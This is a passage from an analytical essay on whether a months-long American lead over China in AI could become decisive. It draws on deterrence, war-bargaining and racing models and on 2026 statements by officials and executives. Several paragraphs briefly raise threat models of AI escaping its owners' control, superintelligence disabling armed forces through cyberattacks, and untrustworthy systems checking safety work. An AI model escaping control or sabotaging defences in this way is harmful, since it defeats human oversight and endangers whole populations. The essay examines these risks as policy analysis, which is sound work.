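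The value of a head start in production depends on how quickly factories can multiply. If robot factories doubled in number every month, a country that started six months before an equal rival would have 64 times as many, but only 1.41 times as many if they doubled every year. China now manufactures more than one and a half times as much as the United States by value, so with yearly doubling, an American head start of six months would not make up for China's larger industry. Nobody knows how fast such factories could multiply, but their speed largely determines whether a six-month lead in AI would matter to conventional forces.

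Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either. A country that can still destroy several cities after being attacked does not need a large economy to deter its rivals. North Korea tested its first atomic bomb 61 years after the United States did, yet the Americans still cannot disarm it safely.

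Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which existing defences stopped "99%" of 300 missiles. But if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through at that rate could have destroyed three cities.

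The leader would need a nearly perfect defense against retaliation. Suppose a rival still had 100 warheads after the leader's surprise attack and fired them all. If the leader had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it would have only a 37% chance of stopping them all. With a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, it would have a 90% chance of stopping them all. The leader could not fully test such a system in advance, and the rival could respond by building more warheads or hiding them better.

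Davidson conceded that he should have addressed nuclear deterrence, but replied that a country with most of the world's economy would probably find a way to disarm its rivals eventually. That may be true over decades, but it is much less plausible over the few months that a country might be far ahead in AI.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it improved military power very suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could build their own systems and stay roughly level. If they saw early that one project was heading for dominance, they could also interfere before it finished.

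That interference could begin with cyberattacks on data centres and escalate to missile strikes on them or on chip factories. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose its deterrent permanently might think a limited war less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman think the leader could avoid this risk only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could still win. They also think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to keep secret. If rivals thought they could win, the leader's own victory would be uncertain.

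Sabotage might cause only a delay, as Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor did, and a country that expected strikes could spread out or bury its data centres. A rival might also wait too long to act, because an accelerating lead looks small until shortly before it becomes large. The threat of sabotage still makes it harder for the leader to gain dominance peacefully.

Hacking is the most likely way to avoid the delays of military procurement. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligent systems might use cyberattacks to disable older armed forces before anyone had built new weapons. This is plausible, since American models have their largest lead in hacking. However, nuclear forces are among the systems that governments try hardest to isolate from outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of them could still leave enough for retaliation.

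*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the first country to build AI with human-level ability in every field could dominate those that built it later. If it could not, the others might still catch up. The leader could become richer and win more disputes without ever being able to stop its rivals' research. Anyone who argues that a lead could be permanent has to show much more than such gains, because rivals must have no way to catch up.

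### Holding on to dominance

A dominant leader could still lose its position if technology approached its limits, because it would run out of new discoveries while followers were still copying the old ones. Davidson accepts this, but argues that the leader might make its position permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that had 90% of the world economy when it became possible to collect the rest could claim most of it, leaving followers with far less energy even if their technology was equally good.

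It is unclear whether a less dominant country could do the same. If the United States had 60% of the world economy, it might collect only 60% of the new energy, and expanding into space would then preserve its lead without increasing it. Davidson thinks the first country to arrive might be able to take almost everything, but he does not try to settle the question. Other countries would have strong reason to prevent this while they still could. The argument also depends on far more industry in space than anyone has come close to building, so it gives little support to the claim that a lead of months in today's AI models could become permanent.

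The leader would also have to keep control of its own AI. Katzke and Futerman make this objection without estimating how likely a loss of control is. If superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of a nuclear power, it could also defeat the country that built it. The feedback that would make a lead decisive would also leave people less time to check whether they could trust each new system. If the AI escaped control, neither country would have a useful lead.

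Advocates of racing reply that the leader could use AI to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present the argument that safety researchers learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones, and that a capable AI might help with the research itself. But automated safety research would have to keep up with automated research into more powerful AI, and someone would have to check the work of systems that might be untrustworthy.

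Even if the AI obeyed its owners, they might not use it for their country's benefit. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled such a system would gain enormous power at home as well as abroad, which could end democracy in the United States. A few officials or executives could then control what began as a national lead.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead long enough to let it slow down for safety. He suggests that it might have to delay by six months during the most rapid progress, and thinks that a two-year lead would make this possible but a two-month lead would not. American models are now about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average, so a six-month delay would use up almost the whole lead. In the accelerating example, if the leader paused one month before T, its lead would shrink from a factor of seven to a factor of two after five months and disappear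 after six.

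## How claims about leads are used in arms race debates

Aschenbrenner wanted a longer American lead so that the United States could slow down without losing it. Others cite a lead of a few months as a reason to stop selling chips to China, to sell it more, or never to slow down.

### One lead, four policies

In the best-known official estimate, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 14 April 2026 that American AI was three to six months ahead of China's, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). He was dismissing a suggestion that China was catching up quickly, and he expected Anthropic's new Mythos model to keep America in front. He also thought losing in AI would mean "game over", according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*.

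Over the next seven months he drew several conclusions from the American lead:

| Date in 2026 | What Bessent said about the lead | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | America is three to six months ahead | Mythos will keep it ahead |
| 14 May | America is in the lead | China will therefore negotiate seriously |
| Late May | China is "trailing substantially" | Policy should balance innovation and safety |
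| 23 June | China getting ahead is the biggest risk in AI | America must keep its lead |
| September | Nothing else would matter if China pulled away | America can't pause |
| 10 November | The two countries will go on competing | They should share testing methods and report serious incidents |

Bessent's description of the lead changed more than the measurements did. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* shows that he made the late May remark while answering questions about whether advanced models needed more government safeguards, which gave him a reason to stress how much America had to protect. Two weeks earlier he had been in Beijing for a summit. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as doubting that the same discussions would take place if China were as far ahead. He wanted the talks to produce rules based on American practices and values, which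 Washington would "roll out" to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

*America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) covers Bessent's June speech. A fuller Chinese account, Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), says he ranked this risk above safety and unemployment. It also says he described himself as a key figure in American AI policy and the lead official on economic relations with China, which gave him reasons to emphasise both the threat and the talks. The threat is also useful at home as an argument against restricting data centres. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are introducing such restrictions at a record pace, and that President Trump has aimed similar warnings at people who want to limit the centres.

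Companies also cite a narrow lead to argue for policies they want. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said DeepSeek's progress showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The submission, which Abiri quotes, also warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. OpenAI asked the federal government to protect it from differing state laws and to let it train models on copyrighted material. Without these measures, it would have had to obey the state laws and might have had to pay the copyright holders.

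In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for tighter export controls on chips, which he thought DeepSeek's success had made even more important. He judged DeepSeek's V3 model close in performance to American models that were seven to ten months older. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it benefits when Chinese firms find chips harder to get.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants to sell AI chips to China, where the company once earned billions of dollars a year. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", and blamed Western regulation and China's cheaper electricity. Hours later he said in a statement that China was "nanoseconds behind America". He has long argued that America leads best when developers everywhere, including Chinese ones, build on American technology. A month after his remarks, President Trump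 agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China, and Huang joined the American delegation to Beijing the following May.

All these people have an interest in the policy they recommend, which doesn't make any of them wrong. But the length of the lead does little to settle their disagreement, because each policy also has an argument from a long lead:

| Policy | Argument from a short lead | Argument from a long lead |
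|---|---|---|
| Race harder | Any delay could lose it | A little more effort could settle the contest |
| Tighten chip controls | Chips are the main advantage America has left | The controls are working |
| Sell more chips | The controls have failed | America can afford to |
| Negotiate | Time is running out | China has reason to listen |

Amodei expects extra chips to help Chinese developers catch up, while Huang expects the chips to keep those developers dependent on American products. This is their main disagreement, and changing the estimated lag from seven months to four would not resolve it.

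Newspapers that report on a lead can also have an interest in it. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the South China Morning Post in July, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot AI and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the article discloses. The same month, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, so a lead of weeks applied at most to some kinds of work just after a release.

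### How Chinese speakers use it

Bessent gave his figure to show that America was still ahead. Within three days, Cheng (2026), in *Report affirms China's AI rise* for the state newspaper China Daily, presented it as an American admission that the lead "may now be as narrow as three to six months". Cheng combined it with Stanford HAI's phrase "effectively closed" and with counts of Chinese patents and papers to announce that the long-assumed American lead had ended.

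Chinese leaders more often cite the country's remaining weakness to argue for self-reliance. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks from AI. That February, the computer scientist Gao Wen had called AI a strategic height over which the major powers were competing, in an article in the People's Daily. The Chinese AI researchers who said in January 2026 that they were behind may likewise have been lobbying for access to Nvidia's chips.

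Chinese diplomats present China and the United States as equals. On 19 May 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them two great AI powers that should work together on developing and governing the technology. This wording suits a government that wants equal influence over any rules. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, as telling a conference in Malaysia that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". He added that China could use its control of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need, to stop the United States. Gao does not speak for China's government or its companies, but an American official could easily cite him as proof that China is racing.

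### The argument for racing

Someone who wants a country to race has to defend more than the claim that its lead is short. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should hurry to build human-level AI, and Abiri identifies three behind the view that it should give up safety rules to do so. Together they make seven premises:

1. Very powerful AI is possible soon.
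2. The country that controls it first can dominate the others.
3. Domination by the rival would be a disaster.
4. The rival is racing, or will race.
5. Safety rules slow a country down enough to matter.
6. The speed gained by dropping them produces a lasting lead.
7. The security this brings is worth more than the dangers of hurrying.

Experts disagree widely about the first premise, and the second, that a lead could be permanent, is doubtful. The third is easier to accept, because few governments would want to live under a rival that nobody could resist, whether or not they think their own country would behave better.

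Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use example payoffs to show why the fourth premise matters. The American result comes first in each cell:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would prefer that both hold back (a payoff of 3 each) than that both race (2 each), but each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then argue that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe for everyone, so they lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1. Neither country has a reason to hold back alone even then, because it would get 0 instead of 1.

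The advice changes if being the only country to race is also dangerous, as it would be if AI built in a hurry escaped its owner's control. Suppose the 4 falls to 2.5. America then does best to do the same as China, whether that is racing or holding back. It should race only if it thinks the chance of China racing is above one in three. The fourth premise is now decisive, and America can influence whether it holds, since racing would give China more reason to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to human-level AI had started. They are unsure what a country should do if it knew for certain that its rival was racing.

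The evidence about China is mixed. Its government emphasizes spreading AI through the economy more than building human-level AI, but Abiri finds that it also loosens rules to help its firms compete. Its final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept political censorship and security reviews. Washington has not offered China a verified pause, so Bessent's claim in September 2026 that China "won't pause" is a guess about how it would respond to such an offer.

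Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the kind of rule. If American firms had to spend an extra month testing each model before release, their public lead over China would fall once, from seven months to six, and then stay there. A rule that slowed American research by 10% would shrink the lead by about 1.2 months every year. If China kept its own pace, the lead would be gone in about six years, though China would slow down too if it were copying American work. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed companies up by reducing uncertainty, and relies partly on research into environmental rules, which seem to have had small effects on competitiveness. That comparison is loose, because a car factory doesn't usually lose its market by being six months late.

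On the sixth premise, Abiri lists three reasons people give for expecting early leaders to stay ahead: rivals can't afford the largest data centres, export controls deny them chips, and customers find it hard to leave a platform they have built into their work. He replies that AI spreads too quickly for these advantages to last. The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, and the cost of training one as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 between 2020 and 2022. He also cites the theft of internal details from OpenAI in 2023 and the movement of researchers between firms.

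These figures show how quickly followers can reach an old level, but leaders also benefit from cheaper training and use it to go further. Abiri accepts that racing might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its infrastructure or make decisive advances in defence. He and his opponents therefore disagree mainly about what a country could do with a lead of some months. It might do a great deal if AI speeds up AI research a lot, and very little if the effect is weak.

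The last premise compares security gains with new dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers, including AI that escapes control, misuse by whoever does control it, and preventive war. Making AI obedient would directly address only the first of these. The true probabilities are unknown, but if each of the five dangers had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 23%. If racing raised each chance to 8%, the combined chance would be 34%.

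One serious argument for racing is that AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so each year of delay postpones those benefits. Supporters also argue that safety researchers may need the most capable models to study, and that a country well ahead can slow down later, while one that has fallen behind has nothing to bargain with. In 2024 an official American commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first. But racing itself weakens the safety research argument. If racing doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it.

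### What people do when they think time is running out

In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that a country which expects to lose an advantage, or to become vulnerable, has a reason to fight early, before its "window" closes. It also tends to rush its diplomacy and put less trust in agreements, because it expects its rival to break them once the rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army and railways would be too strong for them by 1917. Van Evera thought that such windows were often partly or wholly imaginary, but imaginary windows can be just as dangerous as real ones.

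In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon showed that a war like this can start even when both governments are rational and well informed. War takes lives and money, so there is normally some division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. But a rising country can't bind itself to honour that division once it is stronger.

In a simplified version of his argument, two countries divide something worth 100 this year and 100 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes all 200, and each side loses 20 in the war. The declining country would have a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 140 − 20 = 120 to it. If it waits, its chance falls to 30%, and next year its rival only has to offer it what a war would then be worth, 30 − 20 = 10. Even if the rival gives up the entire 100 this year, peace is worth only 110 to the declining country, so it attacks.

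If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 50%, peace could be worth up to 130 to it, and the two countries could make a deal. If war cost each side 50, fighting now would be worth only 90 to the declining country, and a deal would be possible however large the shift. Fearon's result therefore requires a large and rapid shift in power, a war that could prevent the shift at a bearable cost, and a rising country that cannot make binding promises. Nuclear weapons make war much more costly, which is probably the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would cause a war.

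Claims about AI leads can make either country think it has limited time to act. An American who believes the lead is about to vanish has a reason to use it quickly, while a Chinese official who believes it is about to become permanent has a reason to prevent that by sabotage or force. Bessent's phrase for a Chinese victory, "no day after tomorrow", describes the kind of shift that Fearon's argument requires. The steady lag measured since 2023 gives neither side much reason for alarm, unless feedback is about to change it.

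### Close rivals and safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* measures how much teams dislike a rival winning. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster.

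Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*), or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. The follower prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To stay in front, the leader therefore chooses

safety = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 60%. With enmity of 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

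Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams took more risks when they knew more about everyone's capabilities, including their own. Part of the reason is that a team which knows its rival is just behind knows exactly how much it needs to cut safety to stay ahead. This does not mean that governments should stop measuring leads, because in the formula knowing that a lead is small is dangerous only if enmity is high, and knowing that it is large is reassuring. Gan notes that Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) worked out how safely countries would act with different information about each other, and focused on how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. Decisiveness also matters in the simpler model, where enmity (*e*) would be small if coming second were nearly as good as winning.

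The result holds for a one-time contest with one winner, in which being more cautious always means moving more slowly. AI firms release models repeatedly and sell them to customers who dislike dangerous products, so they have some reasons for caution that the analysis leaves out.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that talk of a race could be harmful even if no race existed. It could lead governments and companies to cut corners, make cooperation look like weakness, and start a real race. In the formula, such talk raises *e*. They based their argument on how people respond to rivalry and did not measure the effect. The events of 2026 support them only in part, since Bessent's harshest statements came in the same month as an agreement with China.

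### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". On 12 September 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment.

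Outside evaluation, coordination among American companies, and cooperation with China would each affect the American lead over China differently. Evaluators would slow Anthropic only slightly, and even a month's delay per model would leave American firms ahead. Coordination among American companies could shrink the lead more, because it might slow research itself while Chinese firms kept going. Cooperation with China would remove that problem but would require a way to check that both countries are keeping their word.

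Trump refused to slow AI development. CBS News quoted him in late September as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported his vow never to "stifle" AI. He did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His objection is strongest against rules that slow research year after year and much weaker against testing, since a single month's delay would leave most of the lead intact.

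In the same month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi were due to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit on 18 and 19 November. Two days before the summit, the US government restricted Chinese firms' access to rented American chips.

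### How a lead gives room to pause

In a November 2026 paper, Gan connects this dispute to the length of the lead. The follower he describes is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped, so the leader could pause alone for up to a year and stay in front. But slowing down without stopping can increase the risk of catastrophe. In one of Gan's simulations, a limit on monthly risk cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65% if nobody else is developing AI. If a follower is racing, the same limit raises the world's risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

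A pause by both countries keeps the gap fixed, but their compute goes on growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so the follower could do research twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. Spillover gets no such boost, because it depends on the gap. In the simple version of the model, where the gap is 100 points, the follower's own research would start at 3.4 points a month at the beginning of the pause, 6.8 after a year and 13.6 after two years. Spillover would start at 13.3 points each time. A follower that secretly resumed work would catch up much sooner:

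| Months into the pause | Catch-up time, simple version | Catch-up time, Gan's full model | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.2 months | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 24 | 5.1 months | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The follower's own research is four times as fast, but its catch-up time does not fall to a quarter, because about half of its early progress still comes from spillover, which is no faster than before.

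The last column shows why this could end an agreement. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 1 from racing, and 3.2 from cheating without being caught. A country whose cheating is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 32%, since 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 is about 2.5. Inspectors must reach that chance before the follower catches up. If the catch-up time halves, they must find cheating twice as quickly, which costs twice as much. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

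Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last at least 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. The limit on its length would fall from 18.9 months to 10.9 if the leader needed two months to restart its research after an alarm. The limit would rise to 25.5 months if both countries also did the same verified safety research, because cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more.

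The model poses a problem for people who want both to sell chips to China and to negotiate with it. A follower that started six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for Gan's agreement to begin at the standard cost. Tighter chip controls would give inspectors more time, so Washington's decision to restrict rented chips just before the summit was consistent in theory with seeking an agreement, though it might also have made China less willing to sign one.

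These dates are illustrations. Gan says that some of the values he gives to survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He also assumes that the follower gains something important by passing the paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach the most advanced AI first, so cheating helps the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then. The benefit of a pause also depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe. A two-year pause by both countries cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7% if so, but leaves it at 79% if not.

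Any such agreement would need inspectors who could count chips and audit data centres. The dialogue Bessent described offers a warning channel and an exchange of testing methods, neither of which would reveal a secret programme. It might still help negotiators to agree on what inspectors should look for at a later stage.
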